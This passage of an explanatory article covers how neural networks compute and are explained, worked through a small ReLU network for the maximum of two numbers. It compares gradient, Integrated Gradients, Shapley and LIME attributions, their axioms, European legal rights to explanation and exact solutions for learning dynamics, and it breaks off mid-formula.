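# Explaining deep learning by mathematics and geometry, and the limits of post-hoc explanation

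## What an explanation of a neural network has to do

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer, not a programmer, sets those numbers by adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on examples. Deep learning is the practice of training networks with many layers, which people now use to read medical scans, score loan applicants and write software. An explanation of a network is an account of why it produces its outputs. Researchers disagree about what such an account should contain, where to look for it and how to judge it.

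### How a network computes and learns

The input to a network is a list of numbers called input features, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or an applicant's income and debts. These numbers pass through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by factors called weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes on the total. This total is the neuron's activation. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change.

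Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron's weighted sum before passing it on. Without this step, stacked layers could compute nothing more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Many networks use the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones to zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

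Three hidden neurons are enough to build a network that takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs the larger:

max(a, b) = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) + ReLU(a − b)

Each ReLU term is one neuron, and all the biases are zero. At (2, 1) the three activations are 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. The network works because ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) always equals b, and the last neuron adds a − b when a is greater than b, and 0 otherwise.

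An older theorem shows that every function a ReLU network can compute is a sum of maxima of linear expressions, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, which makes the maximum a less arbitrary example. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (Rueß and colleagues, 2026) builds on this theorem and the identity above.

In practice nobody picks the weights by hand. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what training needs: an architecture, a set of examples, a loss (a number that measures how badly the network does on the examples) and a rule for changing the parameters, which are the weights and biases together. The usual rule is gradient descent,

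new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the loss,

where the gradient is the slope of the loss as each parameter changes, and η is a small step size. Suppose that every weight in the max network is right except the factor w on the last neuron, which stands at 0.5 when it should be 1. At (2, 1) the output is 1.5. With squared error as the loss, the loss is (1.5 − 2)² = 0.25 and its slope is 2(w − 1) = −1, so raising w lowers the loss. With η = 0.1, w moves to 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.16. Training a large network repeats this step for all the parameters at once, a great many times. Only the loss steers the process. Whether a person could make sense of the resulting weights plays no part in it.

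### Why people call a readable network a black box

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" for both proprietary models and models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend. Rudin's example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. She counts deep networks as black boxes because they are too complicated, and publishing their weights does not make them simpler.

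Publishing a neural network's weights does not explain the network. The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, as Reuters reported in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) dates the public release of its weights to 26 July. Anyone with enough storage can look up any of them, but reading them all at one per second would take nearly 89,000 years and yield only a list of numbers. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient of a network, a freedom few other sciences have, and write that the obstacle to a theory is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*".

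Size is only part of that complexity. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published a collection of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that each perform a simple task such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest one its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they failed to understand one with 432 parameters to the same degree. ARC's standard is strict, since it requires calculating the network's accuracy from its weights. The researchers did find several neurons that keep track of the largest numbers so far, which counts as some understanding by a looser standard. But in a talk at the end of August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still presented networks of this size as hard to interpret in full.

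The difficulty comes largely from how neurons combine. For any one input, each ReLU either lets its total through or blocks it. Three neurons allow at most eight patterns of passing and blocking, which a person can go through one by one. A hundred neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, and the network may compute a different function under each.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation may concern one output or the whole function. A local explanation of the max network at (2, 1) would be that the output is 2 because a is 2, and that b made no difference. This is correct near that point, where raising a to 2.1 raises the output to 2.1, and raising b to 1.1 leaves the output at 2. At (1, 2) the roles are reversed, and at (2, 3) b decides the output although a is still 2. The global explanation, that the network returns the larger input, covers all these cases. For large networks a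 global explanation is usually out of reach, so people mostly use local ones, often in the form of feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its part in one output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat this as a narrow problem within explanation, that of dividing up a single prediction. Even for the max network, the local explanation at (2, 1) leaves out the fact that b feeds two active neurons and its effects through them cancel.

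Explanations also differ in their evidence. One approach is to run the network on many inputs and generalise. Suppose someone adds a fourth neuron, ReLU(a − 1000), to the max network and includes it in the output. The altered network is wrong whenever a exceeds 1000 and right everywhere else. Testing it on a million pairs drawn from between 0 and 100 would not reveal the change, but in a network this small, anyone who read the weights would see it. The other approach is to deduce behaviour from structure. If a is at least b, the original formula gives b + (a − b) = a; otherwise it gives b + 0 = b. These two cases prove, without running the network, that the formula gives the maximum for every pair of inputs.

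Deduction is most attractive for explaining rare behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. All three hold together on one input in 10¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure the risk. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the probability of each condition from about a million runs, three million in total, and then multiply the three probabilities. The estimate still uses samples, but the multiplication is a deduction that relies on the conditions being independent. If they tend to occur together, the product will be far too low. The method therefore requires knowing that they are independent, which is a fact about the inside of the network that random testing at this scale could not establish.

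If a model has few enough possible inputs, one can also test it on all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all of the nearly 17 million sequences gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent. The team also worked out from the weights that the models give exponentially more weight to larger numbers and copy the heavily weighted ones to the output. A proof that used part of this knowledge took about four million times less arithmetic than the exhaustive check, but guaranteed an accuracy of only 95.3 per cent. An even shorter proof guaranteed about 70 per cent. Shorter proofs therefore gave weaker guarantees, and the guarantees weakened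 further wherever the team's account did not quite fit the weights.

Explanations also differ in whether a person can follow them. Anyone can check the two cases above. Rueß and colleagues proved that two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of up to twelve numbers. For twelve, their proof relies on a list of 16,536 coefficients, which a program verifies in exact arithmetic. The result holds for every input, but nobody could learn from reading the list why two layers are enough. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) comes closer to giving a reason for six numbers. It places the inputs at the corners of a hexagon, and the symmetry lets a reader follow every cancellation by hand, although a computer search first produced the formula. All these networks are constructions whose weights were chosen to make the proof possible, and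 training does not choose weights that way.

ARC is willing to give up human understanding. It expects that a full explanation of a trained network could be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, and it wants an algorithm that can take such an explanation as input and produce a mechanistic estimate, one deduced from the weights and structure. A machine-checked explanation can also cover a single decision instead of the whole function. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), a verification program searches for a small set of input features that is enough to guarantee the decision, however the other features vary within a set range.

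### What people want from an explanation

The aim of an explanation is often prediction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) ties an explanation's value to how well it helps people predict what a system will do in new circumstances. By that measure, "a is 2" is a poor explanation of the max network and "it returns the larger input" is a very good one.

Engineers want to find faults. Rudin doubts that a separate explanatory model helps much, because engineers then have to troubleshoot two models instead of one. *Prophecy* (2025) instead records the network's own neuron activations over many inputs and extracts rules of the form "when these activations meet this condition, the output has this property". Its developers use the rules for testing and debugging. A verifier can also try to prove that a rule holds for every input that meets the condition. People who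 have to know that a system will never do a certain thing need the guarantee that such a proof gives, because good behaviour on past inputs doesn't rule out a failure on new ones.

People affected by a decision want a justification. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a case in which a mobile operator refused a contract to a customer in Austria because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the explanation must enable the customer to understand the decision and challenge it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the computation is enough. *Explaining Credit Scores*, a legal commentary on the ruling, says the reason is the consumer's need to understand, not the protection of trade secrets. It also objects that experts could have made the formula intelligible if the court had given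 them access to it. The objection has some force, because someone can easily write a short, clear explanation that is hard to check without the model.

For any of these purposes, the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model computes, whether or not it sounds plausible. A customer who is given a plausible explanation based on debts that the model never used will challenge the wrong thing. Beyond faithfulness, different purposes need different explanations. A list of 16,536 coefficients can support a guarantee but is useless to someone refused a telephone contract. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the dispute over whether neural networks are explainable to people expecting different types of explanation. That is probably right, but people who want the same thing, such as a prediction for new inputs, still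 disagree about how to get it.

### The competing views and where they part

Defenders of post-hoc explanation explain a trained model's outputs without changing the model, mostly from its responses near one input. Simon and colleagues want to derive what networks do from the mathematics of training, much as physicists derive motion from forces. Others describe the shape of the function a network computes, starting from the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and acts as a single linear function within each. ARC aims to deduce a particular network's behaviour from its weights. Researchers in causal abstraction match parts of a network to parts of a simpler causal model or program, and test the match by intervening on both. Rudin and others would build models from parts that people already understand, so that less needs explaining afterwards.

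These views differ on four questions. One is whether the attribution scores for one output can be used to predict what the model will do when the input changes.

Another question is whether a network has a single correct explanation. Exchanging a and b in the max formula gives ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) + ReLU(b − a), a network with different neurons but the same outputs. The expression (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2 also gives the larger number, but its terms don't correspond to the neurons of either network.

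The views also differ on whether large networks are simple enough to explain, given that a determined attempt to explain a network with 432 parameters has already failed. Two lines of algebra prove the explanation of the max network for all inputs, but the views differ on whether a comparable proof is possible for the networks that people use.

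## The case for explaining models after training

Post-hoc methods explain a model that has already been trained. Suppose a bank has trained a scoring model and checked its accuracy, and an engineer or a rejected applicant wants to know why it produced a particular output. They can't wait for a general theory of deep learning, and they may not be able to replace the model. Post-hoc methods give them an answer now, usually a feature attribution. Defenders of these methods need to claim only that the answer has a clear meaning and a practical use, not that it is complete.

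### Four ways to score the inputs

The simplest method borrows a habit from linear models. If a model's score is 3 × income − 2 × debts, an engineer can see what produced a particular score by multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's value. A network has no fixed coefficients, but at any input it has a gradient, which here means the slope of the output as each input changes. Gradient times input uses these slopes in place of coefficients:

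score of input i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Near (2, 1), the output of the max network equals a, so the gradient is (1, 0) and the scores are (2 × 1, 1 × 0) = (2, 0).

The method fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets a score of zero, although x is the only input and the output would be 0 without it. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the slopes on the way:

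score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. In the max network, a is the larger number at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so the gradient stays at (1, 0) and Integrated Gradients also gives (2, 0). The two methods agree here because the network has no biases. Scaling both inputs therefore scales the output by the same factor, and the slopes stay the same along the line.

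SHAP takes its scores from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to share a joint payoff among players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players and the output as the payoff. Write v(S) for the output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The Shapley value of input i, out of n inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

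where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the same as adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order, noting how much each raises the output when it arrives, and averaging. An absent input still needs some value, and the simplest choice is its baseline value. For the max network, v is 0 with neither input, 2 with a alone, 1 with b alone and 2 with both. If a arrives first, it adds 2 and b adds nothing. If b arrives first, it adds 1 and a adds 1 more. The averages are (1.5, 0.5).

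Lundberg and Lee instead account for absent inputs by setting v(S) to the model's average output over the data, given the inputs in S. That average is hard to estimate, so in practice they often assume that the inputs are independent. The number of sets also doubles with each added input, so most programs estimate Shapley values from a sample of sets.

LIME, the work of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. The program makes variants of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model on each variant, gives more weight to those closest to the original, and looks for the simple model g that minimises

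Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g),

where π(z) is the weight of variant z and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Usually g is a linear model limited to a few inputs, and its coefficients are the explanation.

When the inputs are numbers, one can draw the neighbours from a Gaussian distribution centred on the input. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that, with enough samples, the slopes of the fitted model equal the average gradient over the neighbourhood. The max network's gradient is (1, 0) where a is larger and (0, 1) where b is larger, so the slope for a is the share of neighbours in which a is larger. At (2, 1) this share is Φ(1 / (σ√2)), where σ is the standard deviation of each input among the neighbours and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The slopes approach (1, 0) as σ shrinks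 to zero, are about (0.76, 0.24) at σ = 1, and approach (0.5, 0.5) as σ grows.

| Method | Question | Result at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | How steeply does the output respond to each input at this point, multiplied by the input's size? | (2, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | If all inputs grow from the baseline together, how much of the change comes through each? | (2, 0) |
| Shapley values | If the inputs switch from baseline to actual value one by one in random order, how much does each add on average? | (1.5, 0.5) |
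| Linear fit, σ = 1 | What are the slopes of the best linear approximation over this neighbourhood? | (0.76, 0.24) |

All of these results are correct. Shapley values give b half a unit because b would have produced an output of 1 without a. Integrated Gradients gives b nothing because b is never the larger number on the path from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, the smaller of two numbers at (1, 3), and call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Their method gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally.

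People seem to favour Shapley values when they divide credit for a maximum. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people how to divide $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, where the group earned as many dollars as its highest score. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, whereas Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline would give the first man all $5. The most common answer agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, the other two methods in the study. This is decent evidence that SHAP matches a common view of fair shares. The gradient is better, however, for an engineer who wants to know what will happen if an input rises slightly.

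### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted the available experiments. A common test is to alter the pixels with the highest attribution scores and see whether the model's confidence drops. But the altered image may look unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower the confidence. They could not find a test that separated the effects of bad attributions from those of bad models and unnatural inputs, so they listed properties that any attribution method should have and looked for methods that provably have them.

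The most important property is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. In the max network that difference is 2 − 0 = 2, and the scores (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5) both add up to it. Completeness gives the scores the same unit as the output and, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), grounds the meaning of their size and sign. If a model sets an insurance premium in euros, a complete attribution divides the difference between this premium and the baseline premium among the inputs, in euros. The Gaussian fit lacks this property because its numbers are slopes. Gradient times input satisfies completeness in the max network but not in the one-neuron example, where it gives a score of 0 although the output rises by 1.

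Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their scores. One can check this by writing the max network as b + ReLU(a − b). The first term has scores of (0, 1) under both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. For the second, Integrated Gradients gives (2, −1) and Shapley values give (1.5, −0.5). The totals are (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5), as before. The two effects of b cancel completely under Integrated Gradients and partly under Shapley values. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) gives a practical reason to want linearity. When several models vote, the attribution for their joint decision is the weighted sum of their individual attributions. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the Gaussian fit also satisfies linearity.

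The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any input that never affects the output. A further axiom, implementation invariance, requires equal scores for any two networks that give the same outputs on all inputs. The version of the max network with a and b exchanged must therefore get the same scores as the original, even though its neurons are different. This is sensible for an applicant, who cares about the decision and not how the network computes it, but it also means that a method that satisfies the axiom cannot show which neurons produced the output.

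Integrated gradients and Shapley values both have uniqueness theorems. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a proof that only methods which add up gradients along a path from the baseline always satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. They also say the straight line is the only single path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Shapley values instead average over several paths, one for each order in which the inputs can change. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that match the model's output, give zero to missing inputs and are consistent. Consistency means that if an input adds at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other inputs are present, its score in the first model must not be lower.

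A second function, a + b − ab/2, shows how these theorems fit together. It equals the maximum at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), the only points that the Shapley calculation uses, so its Shapley values are also (1.5, 0.5), as consistency requires. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, 0.5) for this function but (2, 0) for the maximum, because it depends on how the function behaves between those four points. No theorem can settle whether a good explanation should take the points in between into account, because that depends on what the user wants to know.

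Axioms do tightly constrain attribution scores when a model is nearly linear. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that any method with completeness, linearity and the dummy property gives scores equal to the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to a smooth model change its attribution scores only slightly, the model's curvature limits the remainder, which is zero for a linear model. The max network is linear except for a sharp fold where a equals b. The path used by Integrated Gradients stays on one side of the fold, while the Shapley calculation also uses the point (0, 1) on the other side, so their scores differ.

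### What the methods offer in practice

LIME and the general form of SHAP require only the ability to run the model. They therefore work on random forests, which have no useful gradient, on commercial models that outsiders can query but not inspect, and on future designs. Engineers can also use them to compare different kinds of models. Integrated Gradients does need gradients, but standard software already computes these for training, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 evaluations are enough. None of these methods requires understanding the network first. ARC's researchers could not fully explain their 432-parameter network, but anyone could compute attributions for it in moments.

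Explaining a trained model's predictions was already tolerably fast a decade ago. Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction made by a forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 variants of the input. Explaining a prediction made by Google's Inception network for images took about ten minutes.

The best argument for post-hoc methods is that they reveal faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would not carry over to other texts,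 and the accuracy figure did not reveal this. The example is convincing because the word count independently confirms LIME's explanation, so nobody has to take its scores on trust.

The same procedure can catch leaks in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which the patient's identification number was a strong clue to the diagnosis. A person scanning predictions would probably never notice this, but the number would stand out in a list of the most influential inputs. In their experiments, people without machine learning expertise used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world, and improved a poor one by removing words it should not have relied on.

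Explanation after training is less certain to succeed on unusual networks. In *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025) studied a network that sorts signals in a neutrino detector by the type of particle that caused them. The network treats each signal as a node in a graph and passes information along the connections between nodes. They adapted GNNExplainer, a standard tool for finding the most important connections, and applied it to an event the network had badly misread. If an explanation is good, removing the connections it marks as unimportant should change the network's output very little, while removing those it marks as important should change it a lot. Both removals scored about 0.95 on a scale of change from 0 to 1. Nearly every connection seemed to matter, so the explanation gave the physicists no insight into the mistake.

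The researchers suspected that the connections were redundant, and found that the network did just as well after they capped the number of connections per node. They judged that no single tool was enough, but that several together gave some insight into how the network classifies. This is a more modest claim than is usually made for attribution. The failure was at least visible, because the tool came with a measure of its own quality.

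### Explanations as summary statistics

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) gives probably the most defensible account of post-hoc methods. It defines an explanation as a statistic of a function, meaning a rule that takes a function, a distribution of inputs and one particular input, and returns a short list of numbers. LIME, SHAP values and gradients all fit the definition, and so do error rates and measures of fairness. These statistics summarize a function as a mean summarizes a list of incomes, discarding nearly everything and keeping a number that people know how to use.

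On this view, disagreement between methods is not a problem. The mean and the median of a list of incomes usually differ, and Bordt and colleagues consider it absurd to run a benchmark to find out which is better. Statisticians learn what each one measures and choose accordingly. The scores (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5) would likewise be two summaries of the max network, useful for different purposes, and neither would be the only correct explanation. It would also be unfair to criticize an attribution for leaving out most of the network, since a summary is supposed to leave things out.

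The defence comes with a condition that many methods don't meet. Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation only if it has a clear relationship to an idea that people already have. Counterfactual explanations meet this condition because they give the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction. So do anchors, which are rules that mark out a group of similar inputs with the same prediction. Feature attributions mostly don't. Their makers all set out to measure which inputs are important, but the results differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability, where several proposed definitions turned out to be equivalent.

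That verdict seems too harsh for the methods in the table above, because each has an exact meaning if we ask a narrower question than which inputs are "important". But it fairly describes how people use them. A doctor can't tell from a bar chart labelled "feature importance" which narrow question it answers. Scientists still misread the p-value as the probability that there is no real effect, despite generations of textbooks, and people can similarly misread an attribution score of zero as "this input doesn't matter". Integrated Gradients gives b a score of zero at (2, 1), yet raising b to 3 raises the output to 3. Impossibility theorems and failed tests have since shown how serious such mistakes can be.

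Bordt and colleagues also recommend using the right statistic when one exists. To find out whether a model treats two groups equally, for example, one should compute a fairness measure rather than infer the answer from SHAP values. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications on credit, criminal justice, health care and hiring. They argue that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model reasons about different groups in the same way. But these methods can still reveal differences to investigate. In one of the survey's examples, two otherwise identical loan applicants are both approved, but the explanations show that the model penalises one more heavily for debt, which a comparison of outcomes alone would miss.

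### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

Recent theoretical work has moved from proposing new methods to classifying existing ones. Sarpong and Commey describe every local attribution as the result of up to five choices: what it means for an input to be absent, what to compare with, which path to follow, which neighbourhood counts as local, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. They propose a ten-item checklist so that published studies report these choices along with the scores. For the max network, changing only the neighbourhood moves the slopes of the linear fit from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so a reader can't interpret the slopes without knowing σ.

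Taimeskhanov and Garreau try to rebuild attribution from the bottom up. They consider the usual axioms too restrictive and keep only linearity. Their starting point is the simplest function they can think of, one that equals 1 inside a rectangular box and 0 outside it. For such a function, an input gets a positive score if it lies within the box's range for that input. The score is larger if the box is long in the other directions, because the conditions on the other inputs are then easy to meet. A sum of many small boxes can approximate any continuous function, and linearity says how to add up their scores. As the boxes shrink, the total becomes an integral. With two inputs between 0 and 1,

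score of a = ∫₀¹ f(a, y) dy and score of b = ∫₀¹ f(x, b) dx.

Each input's score is the average output when that input keeps its value and the other varies over its whole range, from 0 to 1. For the max network at (1, 0.5), the output is 1, and the scores are 1 for the first input and 0.625 for the second.

The approach is attractive because these numbers have a plain meaning, but they are not shares of anything. They add up to 1.625, and with this starting score even an input that the network ignores would receive the network's average output instead of zero. Other starting scores lead to other methods, some already in use. For ReLU networks, the integral becomes an exact sum over linear regions. The user still has to choose a starting score, but the construction makes that choice explicit at the simplest level, where it is easiest to judge.

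Applying these methods to a language model requires further decisions. An attribution explains one number, but a language model produces a score for every candidate next word. The user must pick one score, such as that of the word the model wrote, or combine the probabilities of a whole answer. Explaining each word of a 300-word answer separately takes about 300 attributions. The user must also decide how to represent a missing word. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline in which the list of numbers representing each word is all zeros, which corresponds to no word. Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase of the sentence as another possible baseline. Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for long texts, since a prompt of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

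Word scores may also be the wrong kind of summary for such models. Bordt and colleagues want methods that answer specific questions, such as a study tracing a language model's refusals to a single direction in its activations. They count such work on internal features as applied statistics too. In their view, SHAP is one fixed statistic for all functions, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a network by its internal parts, search for a statistic that suits a particular network.

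### What the law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, and a lender whose model is already in use will probably turn to post-hoc methods to provide one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The CJEU interpreted this right in its ruling on the Austrian telephone customer. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions, whereas Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output.

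Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those used in credit assessment and hiring. A person can ask the organisation that used such a system to explain a decision if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

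It is not entirely clear when people can start relying on this right. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. However, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

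On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provision that defines a high-risk system is in Chapter III and does not yet apply to the systems in Annex III. A company could argue that until December 2027 no system legally counts as high-risk under that annex, so nobody can yet demand an explanation under Article 86. It is unclear how a court would respond.

Neither law prescribes a method. A short list of the inputs with the highest scores looks like an account of the "main elements" of a decision, and a lender can produce it without changing its model, but it may not help the applicant. Bordt and colleagues think that SHAP and gradient-based explanations require training in data science, while anyone can read a counterfactual. Suppose the max network computed a credit score from two ratings of the applicant, a and b, and approval required a score of 3. Telling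 the applicant that the ratings contributed 1.5 and 0.5 would be accurate but nearly useless, whereas telling them that they need a 3 on either rating would let them act on the decision or contest it. Attributions may therefore help the lender's engineers, who can check them against the data, more than the people the law is meant to protect.

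## The case for a mathematical theory of training

Attribution methods start from a finished model, whereas Simon and colleagues start from the process that produced it. In a paper published in April 2026 and revised that November, they argue that people should explain networks as physicists explain matter, by writing down the equations of motion and working out their consequences. These equations are already known for a network, but it is hard to get from them to the trained model. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon's research, Kunin contrasts training a network with civil engineering. Engineers design a bridge directly and can use theory to predict when it might fall, but people who train a network design only the conditions under which it learns.

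Simon and colleagues call the proposed theory learning mechanics. Training moves the parameters through a space with one dimension per parameter, and the gradient acts on them much as a force acts on an object. The theory has seven aims. It should be fundamental, with results derived from the description of training, and mathematical, with exact statements about measurable quantities. It should be predictive, so that experiments can refute it, and comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights in one account. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers, and humble, with explicit limits on where it applies. Simon and colleagues expect it to break down for many small or handcrafted networks, so it probably does not apply to the max network.

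They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. Some simplified networks have exact solutions. Very large networks become simpler in certain limits. A few numerical laws hold for many networks. Researchers have begun to understand hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the step size. Quite different networks, trained on different data, often end up behaving alike.

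### A network with an exact solution

The smallest network with two layers has one weight in each and no nonlinear function between them. It multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂. Suppose the right output is always s times x, so that training has to bring the product w₁w₂ to s. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is ½(s − w₁w₂)², and gradient descent in very small steps changes the weights at the rates

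dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂) and dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂),

in time units that absorb the step size. Each weight's rate depends on the other weight, so if both are close to zero, neither moves much. The difference w₁² − w₂² never changes, and weights that start out equal therefore stay equal. In that case the product u = w₁w₂ follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This equation also describes a population growing towards a fixed limit. Growth is slow at first, then rapid, and levels off at s. Starting from u₀, the product reaches half of s at

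t = (1/2s) × ln[(s − u₀)/u₀].

From u₀ = 0.001, a pattern reaches half its final strength after 1.04 time units if s = 4 and 3.45 if s = 1. When the stronger pattern is at its halfway point, the weaker one has reached less than 1 per cent of its final strength. With a single weight, the rate of change is s − u, so the halfway point comes after about 0.69 time units whatever the value of s. Adding the second layer therefore makes the network learn strong patterns before weak ones, even though it does not let the network compute anything new.

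*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) shows that the same equation governs much larger linear networks. The singular value decomposition splits the relation between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with its own strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are suitably aligned, each pattern grows independently, as it would in its own two-weight network. Small random starting weights give nearly the same curves.

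*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a version where both animals can move, both plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals), the patterns that separate animals from plants have a strength of √3, about 1.73. Those that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose have a strength of 1. From a start of 0.001, the broad patterns reach half strength at t = 2.15 and the fine ones at t = 3.45. In between, the network's outputs for the two animals are more alike than they should be. Its score for "a canary can swim" should be 0, but it rises to about 0.35 near t = 2.8 before falling back, even though no example in the data contained a swimming canary. Saxe and colleagues connect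 such errors with the development of children, who also learn broad categories before fine ones and can firmly believe false things on the way.

A linear network can't compute even the maximum of two numbers, so its training may tell us little about networks that can. Saxe and colleagues tested this in 2013 by training a nonlinear network on 32 inputs whose properties had a similar family tree. They found that its learning curves stayed fairly close to the formula, but warned that the match probably depends on the task. *Neural networks* (2023), a later review, reports that design choices that help deep linear models also help nonlinear ones. Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which nonlinear networks learned simple functions before complicated ones. So the order of learning seems to carry over to nonlinear networks, but the exact times do not in general.

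### Lazy networks and networks that learn features

Another simplification keeps the network nonlinear in its inputs but treats its output as a linear function of its parameters. This linearised network is a good approximation as long as the parameters stay near their starting values. A training step on an example x′ then changes the output at x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

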